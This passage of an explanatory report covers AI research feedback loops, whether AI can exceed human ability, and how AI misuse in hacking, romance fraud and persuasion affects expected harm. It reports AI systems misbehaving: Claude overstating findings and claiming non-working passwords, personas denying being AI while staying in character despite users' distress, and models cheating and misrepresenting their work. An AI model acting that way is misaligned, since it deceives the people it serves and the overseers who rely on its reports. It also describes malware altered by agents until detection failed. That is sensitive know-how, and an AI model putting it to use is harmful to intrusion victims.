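Chan and colleagues cite more dramatic estimates of r, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. The central values are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues say that a value above one means progress would accelerate once AI did all the research.

These numbers are compatible with a loop strength of 0.6 because they measure something different. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, r is one of three factors that determine the loop's strength. The other two together describe how much research effort rises when algorithms improve. At present, a 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.6% to research effort. Chan and colleagues assume that with full automation the same gain would add 1%, as in the earlier example of AI doing all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The loop's strength would then equal r.

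Estimates of r differ enough to affect whether the loop passes the threshold. If 1% more efficiency still adds only 0.6% to research effort, the loop's strength is 0.6 with an r of 1 and about 0.7 with an r of 1.2. With an r of 1.9 it is about 1.1, which is above the threshold. Combining the figures this way is crude, because Chan and colleagues' cover only research labour while Cunningham and colleagues' include chips. Chan and colleagues say that the gains from automation have so far been too small to reach the threshold, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

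They also calculate how quickly progress could speed up after full automation. Averaging the three areas gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. In Jones's model, discussed earlier, λ measures researchers' output and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find; r is λ divided by β. With these values, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the ninth would end after about 17 months, and progress would by then be more than ten times as fast as today.

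There are good reasons to doubt this schedule. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their discoveries by 2.6, but duplicated work should keep the figure below two. More likely, the number of chips was growing over the same period and the estimate attributes some of their effect to researchers. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make r look too high. Halving both λ and β leaves r unchanged but lengthens the 17 months to about 32, so people who agree about r could still disagree considerably about the speed.

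The estimates of r are also very uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three areas run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would slow even if AI did all the research. The estimates measure labour by counting people who publish papers, which is a poor guide to the work inside secretive companies. They also mostly leave out improvements made after pretraining, which have been large in recent years and would probably raise r.

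Nobody knows when AI research might be fully automated. Benjamin Todd, as quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated Anthropic's internal figures and concluded that it could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. His estimate assumes that the trend will continue, but only six months of data have been published, showing a rise from 1% to 26%, and the last tasks may well be much harder to automate than the first. In February 2026, Kwa's simple forecasting model predicted 99% automation in about 2032.

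### Why a doubled pace could level off

METR's finding that the growth rate has gone up does not show that the loop is already above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Above that threshold, progress would keep speeding up even if the numbers of people and chips stopped increasing, and at Anthropic both are still increasing. The pace could have doubled in three ways, which lead to very different futures.

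| Cause of the doubling | If people and chips keep growing as before | If people and chips stop growing |
|---|---|---|
| A one-off gain, such as adopting coding agents | The pace drifts back towards the old one | Progress slows down |
| A steady loop with a strength of 0.5 | The pace stays at about double | Progress slows down |
| A loop stronger than one | The pace keeps rising | The pace keeps rising |

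The middle row uses the same arithmetic as the example of the developer whose 10-point gain eventually became 20. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, a loop with a constant strength of L eventually multiplies the yearly rise in ECI by 1/(1 − L), provided the numbers of people and chips keep growing as before. A strength of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast, 0.5 makes it twice as fast, and 0.6 makes it 2.5 times as fast, but none of these loops is self-sustaining.

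METR's central figures also allow a rough check on the estimates of the loop's strength. They imply that AI has raised the pace from about 1.2 to 2 times the old one. If the pace has now settled, the strength is 1 − 1.2/2, or 0.4. That is below Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6 but above the 0.1 to 0.2 from counting researchers as a third of research effort. The true strength is lower if part of the doubling is a one-off gain, and higher if the pace is still rising. METR saw evidence that some growth rates have increased further in recent months.

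A single year of data can't separate these possibilities, since all three rows look the same until it's clear whether the pace levels off. The most informative observation would be a year in which Anthropic's chips and staff grew more slowly but its scores kept speeding up. A further clear rise in the pace above double, without faster growth in chips or staff, would also make the first row much less likely.

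### Waiting for chips

The most concrete reason to expect the loop to stall is that AI systems doing research, like human researchers, need to run experiments. Suppose a laboratory's chips can handle 100 experiments a month, each a hundredth the size of its largest training run. If smaller experiments are uninformative, better algorithms wouldn't let the laboratory run more of them, because it would also use those algorithms in its largest run, and a useful experiment would still need a hundredth of that run's computing power. A million AI researchers would then have to share the same 100 experiments, leaving most with little to do, though they might choose the experiments more wisely.

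Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied whether laboratories can make up for scarce chips with more labour by looking at how companies responded when one became cheaper relative to the other. Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion.

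It's unclear whether small experiments show what will work in large models. The Chinchilla researchers learned how to train a large model by training hundreds of smaller ones, and better methods of extrapolation might let laboratories learn more from small tests. But the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings large gains only when a developer has a great deal of training compute. A laboratory that tested only small models could easily have passed over it.

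Anthropic's experience gives some support to those who expect fast progress. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of chips, data or new algorithmic ideas would prevent further progress there in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident about this, because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the public version. The finding also applies to a company whose supply of chips is growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year, so a laboratory may not discover how badly it needs more experiments until that growth slows.

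Some delays would remain even with more chips. A large training run can take three months or more, and researchers have to wait for it to finish however fast they work. Laboratories can partly work around this by improving an existing model several times before training a new one, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the run. Nobody has good evidence on how much either method can help.

### Gains that get lost on the way

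Another objection is that self-improvement loses some of its gains at every step. AI finds the improvements within its reach and then runs out of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a model that compares this to picking apples, and report the widespread observation that agents make quick progress on an optimisation problem and then get stuck. Some of the improvements agents find don't work in a full-sized model, some overlap with what other agents found, and people have to check them all. A laboratory could therefore have a thousand times as many AI workers as last year while its models improve only somewhat faster.

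The counterargument is that the loop can continue despite large losses, as long as each round returns slightly more than went into it. Each new model may also find improvements that the last one couldn't, and the losses may shrink as AI takes over checking and debugging, which it now does badly. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that fast enough automation can overcome bottlenecks. But Chan and colleagues acknowledge that there is no good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

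The laboratories could supply much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much of their research budgets goes on running AI researchers, which is needed to estimate u. They suggest randomly giving research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and comparing what they achieve. Since that would be expensive, a laboratory could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people around. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If most said that more researchers would hardly help without more chips, that would suggest a much larger AI workforce is less likely to set off an explosion.

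## Whether learning from people can produce more than human ability

More chips, customers and research labour would not take AI past human level if its way of learning limited it to that level. Language models learn mainly from human writing, and developers then adjust them towards answers people prefer. It isn't obvious how either step could produce an ability that no person has.

### The argument for a ceiling

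Pretraining makes a model better at predicting what people write. If most doctors misread a certain kind of scan, a model that predicts their reports perfectly will misread it too. Training would penalize the correct reading, because the doctors didn't write it.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) considers a simple case in which a model learns from several experts in equal proportion and imitates them perfectly. It proves that the model's average score equals the average of theirs, because the model gives each answer as often as the experts do on average. If three chess players find the best move 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, the model finds it 40% of the time and plays worse than the best of the three.

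Training on approval raises the limit somewhat, since many people can recognise a better answer than they could write. But it fails where people can't judge the answers well, as with GPT-4o's flattery. Chan and colleagues warn that people may also struggle to produce useful demonstrations for an AI that is already better than they are. They add that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028.

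The ceiling applies to the quality of each answer. A perfect imitator of doctors, lawyers and chemists would still cover more subjects than any one person and work much faster. It could beat most individuals at a problem that crosses those fields, even if some expert could have given each of its answers. To give better answers than any expert could, an AI would need evidence about which answers are correct that doesn't depend on any one person's judgement.

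### Averaging out people's mistakes

A crowd can supply some of this evidence because its members often make different mistakes. Zhang and colleagues assume in their proof that the model picks each move as often as the players did. Developers can instead make the model pick its most likely move more often by lowering a setting called temperature.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position and 10% choose each of six bad moves. At a temperature of 1, the model copies these proportions. At lower temperatures, it raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The best move's share rises to 73% at a temperature of 0.5 and to 98% at 0.25, which is close to always playing the move that would win a vote among the players.

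Zhang and colleagues tested this with small models trained on records of online chess games from 2023. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated no higher than a set limit of 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500. The models learned to predict the text of each record and were not given a board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature close to zero, the 1,000 and 1,300 models both reached a rating of about 1,500, well above that of any player in their training data. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions, probably those where weak players tend to ruin a reasonable game.

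The third model did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers link this to a lack of variety in its data, since a vote helps only if the voters make different mistakes. A rating of 1,500 is also modest, as Stockfish scored 1,552 at the lowest of the three levels the researchers used.

Averaging therefore can't produce a good move that hardly anyone plays, and it makes a popular mistake more common. Averaging may help explain why a model is more reliable than many of the people it learned from, but it gives little reason to expect abilities far beyond the best of them.

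### Rewards that don't depend on human judgement

AlphaZero, a DeepMind system, avoided the limit of human ability by learning chess from games against itself. According to Transformer, it mastered the game in four hours of training. The rules of chess determine who wins, so training could reinforce a move that helped it win even if every grandmaster would have rejected that move. Its opponent also improved whenever it did, which kept the practice useful.

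In the programming language Lean, a program verifies that each step of a mathematical proof follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. Developers can use this check as a verifiable reward in training, even though mathematics has no opponent to play against.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with hard problems that have known solutions. In 2026, AI began to solve well-known problems that mathematicians had not solved. An OpenAI model settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, and in July GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for more than 50 years. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, said the proof was surprisingly short (Howlett, 2026, *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*).

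The later results are more impressive, but people have checked and understood them to different degrees.

| Problem | Announced or reported | State of verification |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, on whether smooth fluid flow can break down | September 2026 | OpenAI supplied a Lean proof; no independent verification two days later |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis | October 2026 | Human experts have worked through the proof |
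| Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers | November 2026 | Several independent programs accept the proof; no person fully understands it |

The second row comes from Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Later coverage treats the Navier–Stokes problem as solved. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that two mathematicians announced a stronger solution in November.

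The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof with an internal version of Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the actual hypothesis, and several checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check that found no errors and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

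Understanding the proof will take longer. Rubinstein's draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and relies on 13 statements it doesn't prove outright. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede object that a real proof has to give people insight. That is a reasonable view of what mathematics is for, but the lack of understanding makes the result stronger evidence against the ceiling, because nobody could have demonstrated this argument to Claude or reliably approved its steps by reading them.

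People still contributed a great deal. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. He found a substitute for the step in that proof that didn't carry over, and Claude worked out crucial details in areas where he is not an expert. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, a person has also solved the problem, which would weaken the claim that Claude went beyond all human mathematicians.

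Some of the achievement may come from the amount of work rather than the quality of each step. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, generating roughly 130 billion tokens, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. At Chan and colleagues' rate of 500,000 tokens for a researcher's day, that is about a thousand years of full-time work for one person. The rate is for AI research and may not suit mathematics, but with that much work a system could achieve a superhuman result even if none of its agents was better than a good mathematician.

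### Learning from what happens

Most questions can't be settled by a proof checker, but many eventually have an outcome. Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which would let an AI learn from these outcomes even where people misjudge them.

Forecasting competitions are a good test of this. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* explains how some developers improve their systems. They give the AI only the information available before a past event, ask for a forecast, and compare it with what happened. They then change the AI's instructions or sources and run the same question again, which wouldn't work with a human forecaster who remembers the result.

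In July, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people and AI predict events, announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its ForecastBench test. De Neufville had argued a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, but in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) he thinks they are close. He has an interest in the result because he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters, but FRI's test and the Metaculus rankings don't depend on his opinion.

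These results don't show how much of the improvement came from practising on outcomes. Larger language models account for a lot of it, and the forecasting companies also combine several models and buy access to special data. In the process described above, developers adjust what surrounds the model, so its parameters may not change. A better experiment would train two copies of one model, give only one the outcomes of its forecasts, and compare them on events neither could have read about.

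### What users can contribute

Usage data can help with all three ways past the ceiling, but only if it contains the right kind of evidence.

| What users leave behind | What it can contribute |
|---|---|
| Many people's separate corrections to the same kind of answer | Averaging, if their mistakes differ |
| A hard task with a test, such as a program that should run but doesn't | Practice with a verifiable reward |
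| A record of later results, such as whether a repair lasted | Experience of outcomes |
| Hearts and thumbs-up | Averaging, where people can recognise a right answer |
| A question with no answer or result | A topic for practice, but no evidence of what is right |
| The model's own answer, unchecked | Nothing new about what is right |

Training with verifiable rewards has produced the most impressive results and relies least on users. Growing public use therefore contributed little to that part of AI's progress, apart from helping to fund it.

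Customers could matter more as a source of data on outcomes. A laboratory can't find out by itself whether an insurer's new pricing worked or a factory's repair lasted five years. Records of these outcomes could be valuable even to a model that no longer benefits from its users' advice, especially if many copies could combine what they learned, but developers find them the hardest records to collect.

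### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

A reliable check of its output makes a model more useful. During training, the check supplies a signal that can go beyond human judgement. After training, it lets people pick out a rare success from a huge number of failures.

If each attempt at a problem has a one in 1,000 chance of being right, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct answer, and a perfect check will find it. Without the check, someone who picks an attempt at random will be right one time in 1,000. The same model would look superhuman with the check and useless without it. So a spectacular proof is weaker evidence than it seems of how well the model would advise a government or choose a business strategy.

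Feedback can also be too slow. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars. Both improve by trying something and learning from the result, but because of safety and practical limits, the cars have taken decades to develop instead of hours. Chan and colleagues expect progress in biology to rely more on real-world feedback, which is slower, noisier or more expensive than testing a computer program. For example, an AI might have to wait 60 years to find out which medicines slow ageing.

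Research judgement is harder to assess. Chan and colleagues report that AI can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed, and that it has independently found better solutions to a problem in AI safety research. They also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. Tom Reed, the sceptic about AI's data needs, doubts that even a very good automated researcher would be much help in inventing a new approach to AI.

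Research on forecasting suggests why such judgement might lag. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year ago, FRI found AI significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts told the author that AI had probably improved but was still behind the best human forecasters. AI can learn less from outcomes on these questions because only one of the two futures happens. Choosing an experiment involves a similar comparison between how much researchers would learn from it and how much they would learn from the one they don't run.

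There is some evidence that ability carries over from one field to another. Astral Codex Ten puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind systems built for forecasting. Politics and economics are much messier than mathematics, so a model that does well at all three has learned more than how to pass automatic tests. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues more broadly that an AI able to learn law, games and drug discovery quickly would probably have an efficient learning method that worked in other fields too. Nobody has built such an AI, so his argument remains a prediction about what AI research will discover.

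If ability carries over only partly, the result could be the narrow acceleration described earlier, with AI still unreliable at ordinary work. Understanding AI describes a hypothetical model that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding.

### Forecasts of human-level and superhuman AI

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones, each defined by what the leading AI company would choose. AI becomes an automated coder when the company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It becomes a superhuman AI researcher when the company would rather rely on AI alone than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Neither milestone requires AI to be good at medicine, management or physical work.

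In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given only a 50% chance of one before 2029. They changed their minds because of METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that progress there is about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That puts progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the scenario that made the group well known.

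Their forecast depends mainly on the research loop getting stronger. If the loop stayed at its current estimated strength, the pace at Anthropic would level off at about double, and a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive later. Customers affect this forecast mostly through the revenue they bring in. In its August update, the group used revenue as one guide to when AI would automate coding, along with how much AI speeds up programmers.

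Others who take the possibility seriously are less confident. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes AI research projects that take people months.

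Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Cotra also says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. According to the article, even people who worry about AI takeover mostly expect the extreme risks to be a few years away.

Sceptics such as Reed expect a shortage of real-world data to slow the loop. Transformer reports that people on that side of the debate estimate the necessary breakthroughs could take five years, 20 years or longer. These forecasts assume slower progress but don't require a permanent ceiling.

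### How earlier forecasts turned out

Predictions about mathematics have recently been too cautious. Before Alpöge's announcement, superforecasters (people with exceptionally good forecasting records) told FRI there was a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, might come in 2050, which was 24 years too late. The superforecasters' 10% isn't necessarily a bad forecast just because the event happened.

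Predictions about AI have often been too bold. The website AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had judged five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only one had come true, the gold medal in mathematics. The four failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. The site deliberately selects the loudest predictions, so its results are weak evidence about careful forecasters.

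Those forecasters have also made mistakes in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen good reasons to expect an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025, but progress was only about 50% faster than the historical rate. He then underestimated how much AI would speed up research in 2026.

The cautious mathematics forecasts and the bold general ones fit the idea that AI advances fastest where computers can check the answer. Coding is an exception, because the prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 failed even though code is relatively easy to test. But a model's ability to write code and companies' willingness to use it can advance at different speeds, and it is easy to mistake a forecast of one for a forecast of the other.

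Kokotajlo's forecasts changed a lot in a single year. He had previously pushed his expectations back by a few years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he then moved his central estimate for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November 2026, he expected a superhuman AI researcher, the more advanced milestone, in 2027. He may well be right to follow the evidence, but much of the latest change rests on METR's uncertain estimate for a single company.

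## How wider use and greater capability change the harm from misuse

A forecast of when AI will outperform researchers gives little idea of how much damage people will do with it. A model that can't choose a good experiment may still be able to write convincing romance scam messages to ten thousand people at once. The damage also depends on how many people want to do harm, what they have access to and who stops them.

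### A formula for expected harm

One way to write the expected harm from misuse in a year is

H = N × p × d − b

N is the number of people who try to do harm with AI, p is the chance that an attempt would succeed if defenders did nothing, d is the average damage from a successful attempt, and b is the amount of harm that defenders prevent.

Wider use mainly raises N, because more of the people who want to do harm have access to AI and know how to use it. Greater capability raises p, because a better model makes fewer of the mistakes that ruin an attempt. It also raises d, for example by helping an intruder search more stolen files.

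The feedback loops act on different parts of the formula. The revenue loop can raise N, p and d together, since customers' money pays for better models and for the chips that make them widely available. The data loop improves skills that many customers use, such as programming, and intruders need those skills too. The research loop adds to misuse only when its products reach people who would misuse them. But open-weight models are only months behind the leaders, so a laboratory that held back its best model couldn't keep similar abilities from the public for long.

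The table uses invented numbers.

| Case | People who try | Chance of success | Damage per success | Harm before defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1% | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Every factor doubles | 2,000 | 2% | $200,000 | $8 million |
| Twice as many people, but the newcomers are inept | 2,000 | 0.6% on average | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| Twice as many people and twice the success, against smaller victims | 2,000 | 2% | $25,000 | $1 million |

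When every factor doubles, harm rises eightfold (2 × 2 × 2). But the factors can change by different amounts. In the third row, the newcomers succeed only 0.2% of the time, so doubling the number of people raises harm by a fifth. In the last row, AI makes it worthwhile to attack small businesses that no skilled criminal would have spent a week on. Successful attacks quadruple, but the total damage is unchanged.

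One factor can also raise another. If attacks become easier, more people may try them. A person with AI agents can make thousands of attempts, so in some fields it makes more sense to define N as the number of attempts than as the number of people.

How much defence helps depends on whether it grows with the threat. Suppose defenders prevent half of the original $1 million in harm. If they still prevent half after every factor doubles, the remaining harm rises eightfold, to $4 million. If they still prevent only $500,000, the remaining harm rises fifteenfold, to $7.5 million. To keep it at its original level, they would need to prevent about 94% of the new $8 million total.

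The formula works best for one kind of misuse at a time. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that multiplying capability, autonomy and access to get a universal measure of AI risk would hide important differences between the ways AI can cause harm.

Published evidence usually covers one factor at a time. Tests measure what a model can do under controlled conditions. Investigations document what people did with a model, but rarely what they would have done without it, and measuring the harm that AI adds requires comparing the two.

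### Computer break-ins

Attempts to break into computers can be checked quickly, like work in programming and mathematics, the fields where AI has improved fastest. A stolen password, for example, either opens the account or doesn't. An AI agent can therefore try many approaches and keep the ones that succeed.

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the best-known case, in which a group used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of successful intrusions. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude took one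 to four hours to find and test a weakness, and a person took two to ten minutes to review the result.

If people supply only 10% to 20% of the effort, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. That would mainly raise the number of attempts, not necessarily the chance that each one succeeds. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which lowered the chance of success and meant people had to check its results.

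PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that cybersecurity critics doubted the 80-90% figure. Outsiders can't easily check it, because it comes from Anthropic's own records of how the group used Claude. MITRE, which catalogues known attacks, is slightly more cautious about who was responsible and describes the group as likely linked to China. The measured harm is a handful of break-ins, and nobody knows how many the group would have managed using only its own staff.

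A larger study suggests that attackers' use of AI has become more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential effect. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

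Most of these people used AI to prepare attacks. About 69% used it to develop tools such as malicious software, while 6.5% used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those who used it to move between computers had higher risk scores on average. Over the year, attackers used Claude less for preparation and more for work inside networks.

The score is meant to draw attention to worrying cases, not to measure harm. Guru and colleagues add its three parts together so that a case can score above zero even when one part is missing, whereas traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact. For example, someone playing with a programming agent might accidentally create a program that can spread between computers. Multiplying would give zero because the person meant no harm, but Anthropic would still want to know about it.

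The study also can't show how many attackers there are. It reports that the number is growing, but it covers only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail. Better detection may also explain part of the rise in scores, as the study acknowledges. A person's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their score (0.28), which fits the idea that AI gives unskilled attackers abilities they used to lack.

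More recent cases show the damage more clearly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Some involved suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers also copied login tokens for more than 40 companies in roughly 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another case, the attackers took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

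These thefts show how large d can be when one victim holds other organisations' data. They don't show how much AI added, since ShinyHunters was already known for large thefts. Anthropic judges that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. This is reasonable, since its staff saw the records, but it isn't based on a comparison with similar attackers who had no AI.

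The same collection describes a Russian espionage operation whose AI agents monitored whether security software detected the group's malicious programs. When it detected one, the agents altered the program until it no longer did. This automatic check didn't train the model or make it more capable in general, but it let the group use the model's existing ability many times without waiting for a person.

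Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in November, Google's threat researchers described the first attackers they had seen use AI to find and exploit software flaws with no human involvement. John Hultquist, the team's chief analyst, said attackers were exploiting known weaknesses faster and on a much larger scale, not necessarily using new methods. This again increases the number of attempts in the formula.

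One person can now run a broad hacking operation with AI. The security company Acronis investigated an operator who had connected more than ten AI models to hacking tools and gave them orders through messaging apps. According to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026), the activity involved emergency services and government systems in Taiwan, universities in Thailand and telephone data in Mexico. The operator saved instructions and details about targets for use in later campaigns. Attackers can therefore carry what they learn from one job to the next by keeping notes, as other users of AI agents do.

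Wider use of AI also gives attackers more targets. Acronis found over 575 malicious add-ons posing as useful tools for the AI agent OpenClaw. An add-on can use whatever permissions the owner has given the agent, so an agent with access to someone's email and files is a more valuable target than an ordinary chatbot. Attackers can also use AI services through customers' accounts. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, an intruder stole a victim's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

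So far, attackers appear to have done all this without the strongest models. Guru and colleagues describe Claude Mythos Preview as approaching the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting software flaws. But Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos or its other top model, Fable, and attributes this partly to safeguards. The strongest models can therefore do more in tests than attackers are known to have done with AI, so past attacks are a poor guide to what would happen if everyone had unrestricted access to such a model.

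### Fraud

Fraud depends more on patience than on technical skill, and AI makes patience easy to supply. In April 2026, Anthropic investigated a China-based studio that ran more than 20 dating apps. The studio told customers that everyone on the apps was human, but about three quarters of the profiles were Claude personas instructed never to admit they were AI. Users had to buy credits to continue their conversations.

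In two weeks, over 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or roughly 94 for each person. About 350 people, each sending a message every minute for eight hours every day, could send as many in the same time.

The studio still needed some real people to make live video calls and follow users on social media, which persuaded customers that the app was authentic. Better AI video could eventually reduce that need. The case suggests that a scheme can grow a great deal even if AI does only part of the work, as long as that part used to take the most time.

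Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play, so a better model wouldn't necessarily have recognised the fraud. In some of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, people disclosed serious illness or acute distress. The model sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

These figures count contacts and messages, not financial losses. Some of the 25,000 may have left after a few messages, while others may have spent a lot. Official fraud totals are also hard to use because they depend largely on what victims report. Someone deceived by one of these personas would probably report a dishonest dating app or stranger without knowing that a language model was involved. A rise in total fraud could come partly from older methods becoming more common, and AI-run schemes could replace schemes run by people without changing the total.

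### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to test than fraud because researchers can measure people's opinions before and after a conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. The team, led from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether AI could persuade people better than skilled humans who had good reasons to try hard.

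In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader and rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with the change among people who had talked to a chatbot about something neutral.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for an average of eight hours of preparation and could win up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place.

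| Human persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI therefore shifted opinions by about 13 points in the first experiment. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

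The likely reason is that AI supplies information faster. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to messages of human length and speed, its estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6 points).

This result helps explain the finding but makes it hardly less relevant to misuse, because someone running a propaganda campaign has no reason to slow the AI down. A typical conversation in the first experiment took 14 minutes, so a human persuader could hold about 34 in an eight-hour day. At that rate, a million conversations would take one person more than a century of full-time work, while AI can hold many at once.

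The experiments don't show that a million people would agree to talk. Participants had signed up for a study, and a voter who receives a long message from a stranger may delete it. Rival campaigns could also use AI to persuade the same people in opposite directions, and the effects might partly cancel. The 13-point shift is therefore evidence about the effect on people who take part in a conversation, and it doesn't predict what AI would do to an election.

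The final experiment was closer to real life because it involved donating money. AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations to Save the Children. A dishonest fundraiser could use the same ability. The study measures p under favourable conditions, but it does not measure how many people would use such a system to deceive, how many targets they could reach or how much harm would follow.

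### Biological weapons

Few people would try to cause an epidemic, and each would have a very small chance of success, but the damage could be enormous. Suppose ten people try each year, each has a one in 100,000 chance, and a success would kill a million people. The expected harm is 100 deaths a year, even though nobody would die in 9,999 years out of 10,000. A long period without a successful attack would therefore be weak evidence that the risk was small or that AI hadn't raised it.

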